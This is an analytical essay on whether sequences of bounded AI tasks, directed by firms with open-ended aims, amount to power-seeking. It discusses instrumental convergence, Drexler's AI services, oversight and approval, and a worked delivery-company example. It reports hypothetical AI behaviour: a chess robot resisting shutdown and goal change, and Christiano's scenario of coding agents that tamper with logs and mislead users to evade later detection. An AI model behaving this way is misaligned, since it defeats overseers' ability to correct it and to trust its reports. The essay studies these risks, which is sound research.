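# Do sequences of bounded AI tasks add up to open-ended power-seeking by the people and firms that commission them?

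## Bounded tasks, open-ended aims and the actor that might seek power

Writers on AI risk have argued since the 2000s that a capable AI system would tend to gather power, including money, computing capacity, access to other machines and protection against being switched off. Their argument usually concerns a single system with a goal that is never finished. Much of the work that people give to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves, is bounded. Someone asks for a market report or a code repair, and the job ends when the agent delivers it. Such an agent has little reason to gather power, because nothing it did with the power would count towards its result. But the person or firm that commissions the work may well have a reason. A firm that wants to grow this year wants to grow next year too, and it can order a new job whenever the last one ends. The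 chain of jobs may then collect resources, access and influence much as one agent with an unlimited goal would, although no agent in it had a goal beyond its own job.

Suppose the owner of a delivery company commissions AI agents to do one task at a time. Some tasks earn money now, such as filling the empty space in tomorrow's vans, and others enlarge the company, such as searching for a second depot or bidding for a rival's contracts. Each is a *bounded task* because it has a defined result, limited resources and an end, after which the agent stops. The owner's aim is *open-ended* because there is no point at which a company's profit is fully achieved. She is the *principal*, meaning the person, firm or state that AI agents work for and that decides what they do next. The owner and her agents, considered as one actor, form a *human-AI system*.

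*Re-tasking* is choosing and issuing the next task after one has ended. *Re-authorization* is a human's approval, without which the next task does not begin. When the owner types a new request, she does both at once. In a larger firm, a planning program may propose the next task and a manager may then approve it, though the technology does not require this approval.

*Power* here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through money, access, information, influence or force. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on the case for worrying about AI that escapes human control, suggests thinking of power as the number of options an actor has. Other things equal, an actor with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. A second depot gives the owner power in this sense, and so does cash from tonight's deliveries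 if the owner keeps it. The line between earning now and enlarging the company is therefore less sharp than it looks.

### Why different aims call for the same means

The reason to expect an open-ended aim to lead to power is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final aims give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

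Omohundro's stock illustration is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he supposes that its goal is to win as many games as possible against good players, and that it picks whatever action has the highest expected score on that goal. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans that keep it plugged in score higher, and preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal even though nobody wrote survival into its instructions. It also acquires subgoals to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. If an engineer tries to make it care about checkers as well, it has reason to resist, because it would then play less chess. The scoring doesn't penalize theft or violence, and Omohundro concludes that the robot would behave like a sociopath fixated on chess.

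The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He states that attaining any of several things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being achieved "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, protecting one's final goals against change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He restated the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As a commentary at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains it, agents with different ends are likely to "converge" on the same sub-goals because those sub-goals help with nearly any end.

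Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". He points out that nobody would say a normal person has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing one serves most of the aims that people in modern societies have, if only by averting trouble. The thesis is about reasons, which human principals can act on without craving power. The owner of the delivery company may find expansion tedious and still commission it because it makes everything else she wants from the company easier.

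Philosophers disagree about how much follows from the thesis. J. Dmitri Gallow separates two claims that it tends to merge: that power is useful for a wide range of goals, and that very intelligent agents will actually pursue what is useful in this way. He then uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were drawn at random, and finds at best weak support for Bostrom's further conclusion that machine superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. Carlsmith accepts a version of the thesis but insists that it is an empirical claim. One can imagine a system that plans skilfully for a bad objective but never considers plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because its training removed them. Carlsmith thinks this would be delicate to bring about, since the system would have to overlook steps that its own picture of the world shows to be useful.

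### What a limited task takes away

Every step in the chess robot's reasoning depends on future benefits. Bostrom begins his argument for self-preservation by supposing that the agent's final goal "extends some way into the future". Omohundro argues for efficiency on the grounds that a system makes the effort once and benefits over its whole lifetime, and for grabbing resources early because the system can then use them for longer. Omohundro (2009) says in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, that a better algorithm improves performance "forever".

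An agent with one afternoon to fill tomorrow's vans gains nothing from finding a depot that opens in spring, because the work of finding it falls within the task and the benefit comes afterward. *Continuation value* is what the situation left at the end of a task is worth for everything that follows. A chess robot with endless games ahead has an enormous continuation value to protect. An agent that cares only about its afternoon assigns no continuation value and is *myopic*, which in this literature means that it is optimized only for the present step.

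Impatience alone does not have the same effect as an end point. Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent that discounts future resources exponentially would not stop expanding at some date, even though the speed of light limits its holdings to slower, polynomial growth. The same discount, he reasons, would shrink both the gain from a space probe launched a hundred million years from now and the cost of launching it.

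A defined result is not enough to make a task bounded either. In another footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, since each check slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. If acquiring resources carries no penalty and no other action scores higher, the agent keeps acquiring them without limit. The definition of a bounded task therefore includes limited resources and a real stopping point as well as a defined result. A job can look limited to the person who orders it and still lack one of the three.

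Even a properly bounded task can give an agent reason to gather power that is useful before the task ends. Limits on time and scope weaken the case for gathering power slowly much more than the case for gathering it quickly. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the arena because it helped them in the game. The hiders, for example, locked a ramp in their own room so that the seekers couldn't use it to get in. Likewise, if another department's passwords would help an agent fill the vans faster, the agent has a reason to obtain them this afternoon.

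### Where the open-ended aim is

Even if an agent doing bounded tasks has no open-ended aim, the person or firm commissioning them may have one. On his blog, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro summarized the argument for resource-seeking in 2016: if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better chess, you should try to get more resources. The same reasoning applies if the goal is profit. He added that the drives apply to any system that is trying to accomplish something, and named committees and companies among his examples. He extended the logic to firms without giving data on them, so we can infer what a company with a simple, unlimited goal would have reason to do, but not whether actual companies have such goals.

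Treating a company as an actor with a goal is a modelling choice. Philosophers who count some groups as agents require a group to have something that works like beliefs, something that works like desires, and a capacity to act on both. A sole owner meets this test trivially. A large corporation may meet it without any one person in command. Apple, for example, dismissed its co-founder Steve Jobs in 1985 and carried on. Carlsmith counts nations and corporations as human agents for his purposes, though he adds that this need not mean they are innocuous. He notes that human abilities constrain these organizations and human values guide them in ways that would not hold for a company without people.

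Bostrom's idea of "teleological threads" helps explain why the owner and her agents might count as one actor even though the agents come and go. Writing about future software that could copy itself and swap memories, he suggests that it may be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. The agent that fills the vans on Monday and the agent that drafts a bid on Thursday may not share memories or even run on the same model, but both jobs serve the owner's aim and so belong to one thread. The comparison is weaker because the owner is human, and Bostrom remarks that people often seem content to let their goals drift. An owner may tire of growth, sell the business, or decide that one depot is enough, and the thread then ends without any safeguard having stopped it.

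Whether a reason to seek power is worth acting on also depends on circumstances. Bostrom accepts that expansion may be a poor investment for agents without easy ways to acquire resources, and that an agent that starts later than its competitors may find everything already taken. Carlsmith gives an everyday example: few people would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are so poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If AI agents cut the work of a site search or a bid from a month of staff time to an afternoon of computing, some principals who never sought much power may find it worth pursuing, even though their aims haven't changed.

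### Neither a rogue agent nor a single misuse

Carlsmith's report is instead about *misaligned power-seeking*, meaning active efforts by an AI system to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives. He contrasts this with ordinary malfunction. For example, a program that runs an electrical grid might supply only one of two towns in certain storms. This does harm, but the program is not seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its calculations, or resisted efforts to take it off the grid.

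Power-seeking by a human-AI system does not require such a fault. Each of the delivery company's agents may do exactly what the owner asked, in the way its designers intended, and the company may still come to hold the whole town's depots, contracts and customer data. Training the agents to follow instructions better would not prevent this and might even speed it up.

Misuse is different again, because a reviewer can recognise the harmful act from a single request, such as an owner telling an agent to break into a rival's booking system. A chain of tasks is harder to review because each request may be unobjectionable and the pattern appears only across the series. Real cases will mix these. If an agent oversteps its instructions and the principal quietly keeps what it obtained, both the agent's fault and the principal's aim belong in the explanation. Calling something power-seeking here does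 not imply that it is illegal or immoral, since most of what firms do to grow is lawful and some of it is welcome.

### Four questions and the evidence that bears on them

Bounded tasks can combine into long-range effects only if there is a mechanism by which each job builds on the results of the one before. Evidence that they do combine would be a proof, an experiment or a documented case in which a series of short tasks reached an outcome that no single task aimed at, and came close to what one far-sighted planner would have achieved. Evidence against it would be sequences that fail because each agent starts without what its predecessor learned, or because errors accumulate faster than gains. Firms grew large long before they had AI agents, so the growth of a firm that uses them proves little without a comparison.

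*Does the principal's aim supply a motive to gather power?* To answer this, it helps to compare principals with different aims in similar circumstances. The thesis gains support if a charity, a retailer and a ministry all start acquiring data and control over their suppliers once they can do so cheaply. It loses some if many of them take the immediate benefit and stop. Gallow's distinction applies here, because it is easier to show that a second depot would help the owner than to show that she pursues it for that reason. A company can also grow simply because customers like its service, so the test is whether it gives up earnings now for means it can use later.

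A record of approvers refusing or altering tasks, and doing so more often for tasks that add to the principal's power, is better evidence that human approval limits the result than the mere existence of an approval step. An approver who accepts nearly everything, or who judges each request on its merits without seeing the total, limits very little. Refusal rates also can't show whether anything limits the principal's own wishes. The owner of the delivery company approves the search for a second depot because she wants one, so her approval keeps the agent in line with her wishes without checking the wishes themselves. Much of the disagreement over Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services proposal, in which advanced AI would consist of many task-specific services instead of one general agent, is about how much one can expect from the humans who direct the services.

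*What changes when software gives the approval?* The owner may replace her daily requests with a *standing objective*, such as "expand the business", which stays in force and from which software derives new tasks. Each agent that carries out a task may still be bounded, but the arrangement has no end unless somebody supplies one, and it no longer waits for a person to approve the next task. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human criticism of machines may be ineffective until long after it is relevant, as when a driver's senses report the danger only after the car has hit the wall. To test whether automation matters, researchers could compare the same work done with and without a human between the steps. It would be evidence that automation matters if the software version chose more resource-gathering tasks, or reached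 the same position before anyone could have objected. It would be evidence against if the software loops stalled, wandered off the objective or halted at a fixed budget, or if human approvers let through everything the software does.

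## The argument over bounded AI services under human direction

The claim that limited jobs can add up to unlimited power-seeking is easier to test in pieces. Applied to the delivery company, it runs:

1. The owner's aim has no end point.
2. The tasks combine, because each one leaves something behind (cash, customer data, a depot) that later tasks can use.
3. The owner chooses tasks that serve her aim, including some whose benefit comes long after the agent has stopped.
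4. Therefore the owner and her agents, taken together, behave like an *open-ended optimizer*, an actor that keeps pushing towards one goal and never counts itself as finished.

The conclusion applies more strongly to some principals than to others. An owner who forgets her plans from month to month fits the premises only loosely, and her company will keep changing direction. How closely a real principal fits depends on how well the tasks combine and how consistently someone chooses among them. Most of the published dispute is about those two factors, since the writers largely assume that some people and firms have open-ended goals.

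### Services instead of a single agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the fullest case for building advanced AI out of bounded parts. It describes a stock of *services*, each of which performs some task such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a plan. One of the services is developing new services, so the stock can grow until it covers nearly everything people want done. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. Agents are one kind of product in this system, and no agent needs to be in charge of the whole.

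Drexler gives the example of Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given. A more intelligent version would translate the sentence better, but its task would still end there. Drexler relies on Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. People usually cite the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible goal, but it also implies that such a system could have a limited one.

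He also argues that stronger optimization can make a bounded system safer. If the objective covers only effects within a set place and period, and penalizes the system for the resources it uses and for side effects that people care about, then gains after the deadline add nothing to its score, while the computing needed to plan for them still lowers it. A better-optimized system therefore does less of that planning. Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips has no such penalty for using resources. Designers also control what enters and leaves each service. A component cannot pass on information it never received, and engineers can keep the memory of one job separate from the learning that carries over to the next.

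Drexler argues that managing these services need not bring back an unlimited goal, because management also breaks into bounded jobs, such as asking users what they want, configuring a system, monitoring its quality, pooling data across jobs and upgrading the software. Each of these can finish on time and within a budget. But pooling data and upgrading software also carry the results of one job into the next. If one agent records a company's routes each week and another uses the records to retune its route planner, both agents stop when they should, yet the planner keeps improving. So his account of management supports the premise that tasks combine.

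He finds it hard to think of bounded human goals that other means could serve more readily than AI services can, but he makes an exception for goals that are explicitly about optimizing the world. "Make the company as profitable as possible" is closer to those goals than to a bounded one like translating a sentence.

Whether even a single service stays bounded depends on what its objective rewards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, discusses *oracles*, systems that answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. If an oracle's only objective is to minimize its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the future easier to predict and to manipulate users into asking questions with predictable answers. Scoring it only on the current question would remove most of that incentive. The two objectives differ by a few words in a specification,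 so a busy principal could easily miss the difference.

### Whether the parts share an aim

Even if every service is bounded, a large collection of them might act as one agent. Drexler says that informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed this, and he calls the case for it extraordinarily weak. His argument starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a basic result in decision theory. If an agent's choices under uncertainty meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, it does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), then some function *u* gives a number to every outcome *o*, and the agent always picks the action *a* with the highest expected value of *u*:

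EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

The utility function in the theorem can be trivial, so the theorem does not show, as people sometimes think, that any sensible AI must be a maximizer with large ambitions. An agent that never does anything satisfies the conditions, as does one that values all outcomes equally. So does an agent that acts only once, since it has no other choice to be inconsistent with. A translation service can therefore be perfectly rational and extremely capable while its utility function covers only one sentence.

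The theorem is also about individuals. There is no standard way to merge several agents' functions into one, and game theory has many cases where rational agents produce a result when all of them would prefer another. Suppose the delivery company has two agents hiring extra vans, each scored only on the vans it secures. They may bid against each other and leave the company paying more for the same vans. Drexler adds that a client can set services against each other, with one proposing a plan and another looking for faults in it. A client can also switch from one agent to its competitor, which anyone who treats the collection as a single entity assumes is impossible.

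This is a good argument that services need not merge into an agent on their own. It is weaker against the claim about the owner and her agents, because that claim doesn't depend on the agents sharing an aim. The owner has her own aim and picks among their outputs. When one agent drafts a bid for a contract and another criticizes the draft, their objectives conflict and her bid improves. Drexler himself says such conflicts are "features, not bugs" from the client's point of view.

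His argument is stronger for an economy than for a firm. In an economy, thousands of principals order services for opposed purposes, so no single aim governs the total. The owner's rivals also have agents, which may outbid hers or find the flaw in her contract. One principal's services could therefore plausibly add up to an open-ended optimizer, but competitors may hold that principal back even when nothing inside the company does.

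### Gathering power without a plan to gather it

Drexler accepts instrumental convergence for goals of indefinite scope and duration and denies it for bounded ones. He finds that every item on Bostrom's list of convergent means still appears in his world of AI services. He calls them *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light without intending to. Software survives by being useful and not disrupting its own operation. Security services protect other programs against tampering. Research services produce smarter systems and better hardware, one limited project at a time. Services acquire resources by selling something people value, or by theft and fraud. He observes that entities in the global economy already pursue all of these, and he expects AI to advance them even if no individual agent seeks them.

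He resists calling this a will. Ecosystems and economies also move in consistent directions, and he thinks it is a mistake to treat them as if they schemed. The distinction matters in practice because an agent with long-range plans might anticipate attempts to stop it and take precautions, while a plant growing towards the light does not. Someone who wants to curb a tropism can change the local incentives without expecting the system to outwit them.

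A firm lies somewhere between the two. The agents that win contracts and gather data have only local incentives, but the owner sees their combined effect, expects objections and can order work to answer them. She may commission a legal memo on how to keep a competition regulator away and a publicity campaign to win over the town council, each a limited job. Through her, the company has the foresight that a tropism lacks.

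Drexler also says that the services could empower bad actors, and that people could use them to build dangerous long-range agents. He calls for further study of how coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behavior. Because he sees "no bright line" between agents and non-agents, he wants research that helps engineers design stable and transparent systems, and research that uses the theory of agents to work out what a misbehaving collection of services might do. A particularly difficult problem, he says, is that humans may, or are likely to, build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as a money-maximizer. The delivery company would be very close to this example if its owner's aim were written into the software.

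### Who keeps the strategic decisions

Much of the reassurance in this picture depends on people continuing to choose what the services are for, and Drexler gives reasons to think they will. He separates tactical decisions, where speed is critical, from strategic ones, where it usually isn't. Machines will handle missile defence and high-frequency trading because humans are too slow. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and vaguer criteria for success. An AI system that can make an excellent strategic decision can also offer several excellent options, so a leader gains little by letting it decide. He notes that American nuclear strategy took shape over decades, yet provides for an overwhelming response at very short notice. In an emergency, a leader could scan the options and choose by instinct. He concludes that senior people will keep their authority unless someone dislodges them.

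Drexler's argument about what leaders will want is persuasive. But an owner who keeps the strategic decisions will make them to serve her own aim, so if Drexler's prediction is right, the premise that the principal picks tasks to serve that aim is also right. Drexler also allows that human-approved strategies could give systems great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. An owner who makes broad use of that flexibility approves one strategy and sees few of the tasks that follow from it.

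Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, doubted that people would stay in charge. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he imagines a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out, so there is no reason to keep the executive. Each such removal saves money, and the narrow systems gradually consolidate into one that makes decisions and takes actions. Somebody may well give that system an unbounded goal, such as "maximise shareholder value". By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Ngo warns that he may have misrepresented Drexler in places, but this account fits what Drexler wrote about money-maximizers.

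Drexler and Ngo appear to disagree about incentives. Drexler asks whether leaders would choose to give up authority, and Ngo asks whether a firm could afford to keep them. Shareholders can decide the second question without consulting the executive. Drexler partly anticipates this when he says that leaders may lose their positions because more powerful people have stopped trusting them. If shareholders replace an executive with software, they remain as human principals, but they review quarterly results, whereas the executive reviewed each proposal. The practical question is then how much an approver adds between tasks and how much delay approval causes, and data from deployed systems are better evidence on this than argument.

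Ngo's other worry is the part of the system that combines the services. Combining narrow modules for an unfamiliar job requires a broad understanding of the world, so he expects an *overseer*, a service trained to allocate the others. It would need to follow complex plans for as long as they take, so its work would be hard to limit to short episodes. If it had a goal, it could use every other service to reach it. Ngo guesses that Drexler would answer by splitting the overseer into bounded services as well, and he says the real disagreement would then be whether the split version could compete with an undivided one.

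He doubts that it could. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he can't see how separate services would share that work. He also expects modules with roles people can understand to be outcompeted by modules that learn how to work together, because people don't know what the best internal arrangements look like.

These doubts weaken the worry about chains of bounded tasks. If bounded services combine badly, a principal who relies on them will fall behind one who uses a long-range agent. The danger then comes from that agent, which people build because the chain performed poorly. If bounded services combine well, the chain is competitive and the main concern is the principal's own aim. Ngo's position mostly concerns the first case, although he argues separately that a working system of services would look more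 like an open-ended agent than Drexler allows.

### The firm with a human at the top

In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that bounded AI under a human would be competitive. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. The essay responds to the fear that AI systems with long-range goals will overpower humanity. Barak and Edelman say such systems would have to beat humans who also have AI, which is much harder than beating humans alone.

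Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, such as choosing stocks today to maximize next week's return, from long-term goals, such as finding a strategy that maximizes a company's value over a decade. A client can evaluate a bridge design or a piece of software on its own merits when it arrives, but nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that for AI to take control, some powerful AI would need to have long-term goals and also dominate several key domains, so that a firm restricted to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They doubt that AI with long-term goals would dominate in this way.

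Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model is much more accurate than a crude one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They expect the same of markets and politics, where large numbers of people react to one another. Extra intelligence would then help a great deal with engineering and much less with ten-year strategy. If an AI adviser proposes selling a product at a loss to gain market share, its human client can follow the reasoning. An AI chief executive would be worth appointing only if it found plans that nobody else could check, like a chess sacrifice justified by a vast tree of moves and countermoves. They see little evidence that such plans work outside games and doubt that a sensible board would trust one.

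Barak and Edelman argue that raw information-processing isn't the key to leadership, citing test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2 above it, although the executives earned around three times as much. If information-processing were the key, they reason, executives would come from the extreme top of the distribution. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied in the comments, thought one could conclude almost nothing from this, because experience also matters a great deal, there are many kinds of cognitive ability, and firms don't select their leaders perfectly. He added that high pay for unusually clever executives, who can often move between companies, might even suggest that ability has a large effect on how firms perform. His statistical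 criticism looks right to me, and differences among people are also weak evidence about a system well outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman also make a technical argument. Suppose a system receives a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the end with a useful signal is (1 − *p*)^*H*. With a 5 per cent risk at each step, about 60 per cent of ten-step attempts avoid a dead end, but only about 0.6 per cent of hundred-step attempts do. They infer that developers will train some powerful systems on short-term objectives, and that these systems will tend to pursue those objectives. Some of their evidence is out of date, because reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had had little success outside games when they wrote and is now a routine part of training AI agents. The formula still holds, but developers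 can reduce its effect by rewarding intermediate steps.

Barak and Edelman's conclusion reassures mainly those who fear AI that acts for itself. If a human with short-term AI can match a fully artificial strategist, then a human with an open-ended aim loses little by using AI only for bounded tasks. They say that people will use AI for warfare and manipulation and that powerful humans have caused mass suffering, but they treat those risks as outside the scope of their essay.

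Unpredictability limits what an owner who directs AI services can plan, since neither she nor her software can map out ten years of rivals' moves. But that doesn't mean she will gather less power. Cash, spare capacity and good customer data are worth more when nobody can predict which opportunity will appear, because they are useful whichever one does. An owner who knew which depot she would need might want only that one, while an owner who can't see far ahead has reason to want several. So the argument from unpredictability counts against intricate long-range plots, but hardly at all against the simpler habit of accumulating useful things.

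### How correction can lengthen an agent's horizon

Christiano agreed with much of the essay. He thought that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay the point at which alignment problems become fatal. His main objection was that the ordinary process of correcting an AI system's mistakes might give it long-term goals that nobody asked for.

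He supposes that a firm wants an AI to write code for its business. The firm can train the AI by reading the code and its explanations, or by running the code and seeing what happens, including what users say in the first hour. Results are usually the better guide, so firms will be under pressure to use them. But training on results rewards whatever makes the first hour look good, which includes both good code and code that hides evidence of trouble, alters the logs or misleads users. Some weeks later the firm discovers a few of these tricks, perhaps because customers have left or the records of resource use were false. It labels the tricks as behavior to avoid and trains the AI on them.

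The system could learn from this not to tamper, or it could learn only to avoid tampering that the firm would eventually catch, in which case it has a reason to consider what people find out weeks after the job has ended. Each round of late correction favors systems that look further ahead. Christiano compares this to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its test instead of what the test is meant to measure. He adds that this can happen without any system changing its goals. If 95 per cent of systems have short-term goals and 5 per cent have long-term ones, the majority may take short-term opportunities, get caught and be removed in training, leaving those with long-term goals. He made a "wild" guess of a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept to roughly the methods of the time.

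A commenter in the same thread objected that the scenario requires businesses to ignore the danger. The commenter argued that systems that tampered would not hide it perfectly, and that firms have strong reasons to avoid software that deceives them, much as they avoid dishonest accountants. Christiano answered that a firm could quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt its profits, and that this quick repair is what worries him. Both assume that the firm acts in its own interest, but they disagree about whether a repair that protects profits would also remove the cause.

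His argument is the most serious challenge here to the idea that a task's end protects everyone involved. Bounding the task was supposed to keep the agent from considering continuation value, but training brings it back. For this to happen, the developer has to feed incidents that came to light late back into training. An owner who merely refuses a proposed task doesn't change the model, and a firm that rents its agents usually doesn't feed incidents into training itself. The risk therefore depends on what developers do with the complaints they collect from customers.

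Carlsmith addressed the same issue in 2023. He expected strong incentives to apply AI to goals such as a company's profit over the next year, but noted that developers can't train a system directly on such a goal because repeated year-long training runs would take too long. A developer might instead reward short-term behavior that seems likely to bring long-term profit, which risks producing a system with long-term goals nobody intended. Alternatively, people might build agents from trained components without training the whole agent on whether it achieves the user's long-term goal.

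He held that systems with short horizons can together generate optimization power over long horizons, and that this is safer than a single agent with long-range goals. He also held that people can turn such a combination into a single agent with long-range goals. His view supports the premise that tasks combine, and it explains why the human's role matters so much. The owner could turn her route planner, site-search agent and bid writer into a more dangerous system without retraining them, by connecting them to a program that picks the next job.

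### Genies, sovereigns and the word "agent"

Bostrom had considered a similar contrast in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives in the world. Bostrom thinks the owner's ability to order a genie to stop adds little safety. If the genie has made the existing command its final goal, it has reason to disregard the order, so the order works only when the failure is mild. A genie could show its owner a forecast of the results and ask for confirmation before acting, but designers could build the same preview into a sovereign.

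His comparison is about whether the machine obeys. Even with an obedient genie, an owner who issues one command after another for twenty years may end up roughly where a sovereign with her goals would have taken her. Unlike a sovereign, the genie pauses between commands, which may give her time to change her mind and a court or regulator time to intervene. A pause of a few seconds may be too short for anyone but the owner to use.

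Some of the disagreement in this literature is over words. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines *functional agency* as the ability to take goal-directed action, model outcomes, and adapt when its model of which actions lead to which outcomes changes. On that definition, a system can be highly agentic because of how its parts interact, even if each part is much simpler. The paper adds that designers have to provide the conditions for these capabilities. The delivery company would count as an agent, and probably did before it bought any AI. Drexler would object that calling the company one agent hides the fact that it has parts people can question, replace and set against each other. Both descriptions can be true, and the choice between them affects where people look for trouble but not what the company will own in five years.

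Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on vocabulary. Ngo and Drexler make conflicting predictions about whether bounded services can match a single undivided system on complicated work, and about whether firms will keep people in strategic roles once they slow the work down. Barak and Edelman expect long-range planning to add little beyond what a human with good tools can do, while Christiano expects long-range goals to appear even where nobody wants long-range planning. Benchmarks, company records and training experiments could provide evidence on all of these disagreements.

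Formal work can address a narrower part of the dispute, the premise that tasks combine. A long plan can sometimes be split into single steps without loss, provided that someone or something correctly values the position reached at the end of each step. In the delivery company, the owner does this when she decides whether a second depot is worth more to her than the cash.

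## Formal results on chains of short tasks

The owner's choice between a depot and cash is a small case of a problem that the mathematician Richard Bellman solved in the 1950s. His method, *dynamic programming*, covers any plan made in stages, where each choice brings an immediate return and also changes the starting position for the next. Bellman noticed that the later part of a best plan must itself be the best plan for the position it starts from, since otherwise the planner could improve the whole by replacing that part.

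A planner can therefore work one stage at a time. Write *s* for the company's present state (its vans, cash, data and contracts) and *n* for the number of rounds left. The most the company can still earn is

*V*(*s*, *n*) = max over *a* of [ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(*s*′, *n* − 1) ], with *V*(*s*, 0) = 0

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate return from action *a*, and *s*′ is the resulting state. The last term in the brackets is the continuation value, averaged over possible outcomes if chance affects the result. An agent that picks the action with the highest sum makes the same choice as a planner who laid out all *n* rounds in advance. The agent needs only two numbers for each action and can stop when its round ends.

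Splitting a long task into rounds loses nothing as long as returns from different rounds add up, the state includes everything from the past that matters later, and the continuation values are correct. Companies meet these conditions imperfectly. If Monday's agent promises a customer a discount and Thursday's agent has no record of it, Thursday's agent may make the wrong choice even if it calculates correctly.

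### Four rounds in the delivery company

Suppose the delivery company has four rounds ahead of it and a capacity *K* that starts at 1 (the figures are invented). In each round an agent either sells, which earns 10*K*, or expands, which earns nothing and triples *K*. An agent scored on immediate income always sells, so four such agents, one per round, earn 40 in total.

Now the owner adds continuation values to the scores, working backwards from the end. With one round left, the best move is to sell, so capacity *K* is worth 10*K*. With two rounds left, selling twice earns 20*K*, while expanding and then selling earns 30*K*, so *K* is worth 30*K*. The same reasoning gives 90*K* with three rounds left.

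| Round | Capacity at the start | Score for selling | Score for expanding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 0 + 270 = 270 | expand |
| 2 | 3 | 30 + 90 = 120 | 0 + 270 = 270 | expand |
| 3 | 9 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 0 + 270 = 270 | expand |
| 4 | 27 | 270 + 0 = 270 | 0 + 0 = 0 | sell |

The chain expands three times, sells once and earns 270, nearly seven times what the four sellers earned, although no agent in it plans beyond its own round. Only the continuation values account for later rounds, so whoever sets them decides how much capacity the chain gathers.

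The values needn't be accurate. If the owner thinks each unit of capacity will be worth *c* after the round ends, expanding scores 3*cK* and selling scores 10*K* + *cK*, so expanding wins whenever *c* is above 5. The true values of *c* for the first three rounds are 90, 30 and 10, so an owner who simply guessed 6 in each of those rounds would still get the full 270. But if she also guessed 6 in the last round, her agent would expand a fourth time and the company would earn nothing.

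How she uses the values also matters. If she uses them only to choose the next task, the agent that searches for a depot needs no interest in depots beyond its instructions. But if she includes them in the agents' scores, each agent has its own reason to raise whatever she counts as capacity, perhaps by inflating the count. Training an agent on a far-sighted overseer's approval has a similar effect.

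### Smaller aims, slower approval and no deadline

An owner who is content with 40 never needs to expand here, because four sales earn that much and she has time to make them. With only three rounds, selling alone would earn 30, while expanding once and selling twice would earn 60, so even she would have a reason to expand.

Risk has the same effect. Suppose each sale has a one-in-ten chance of failing and earning nothing. Four sales reach 40 only if all succeed, a probability of about 0.66. Expanding once before selling raises the probability to 0.97, and expanding twice raises it to 0.99. A third expansion lowers it to 0.90, because everything then depends on a single sale. Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips is in a similar position. But this owner stops at a capacity of 9, a third of what the owner who wants as much as possible builds, so a limited aim still reduces how much she gathers.

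Slow approval can hold back a company that is building capacity much more than one that only sells, even if the approver never refuses anything. If only two rounds fit before the deadline, the best total is 30, from one expansion and one sale. Three rounds allow 90 and four allow 270, so each lost round cuts the best total by two-thirds. A company that only sells loses 10 for each lost round.

Without a deadline, the owner can always do better by postponing her first sale once more, so, unlike a real company, she expands forever and earns nothing. Discounting prevents this only if she values money in the next round at less than a third of money now, because capacity triples each time she waits. A real town, however, has a limited number of parcels. If it has work for a capacity of at most 9, an owner without a deadline expands twice and sells from then on. Her aim is still open-ended, but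 capacity above 9 does not serve it.

### Power when the aim is unknown

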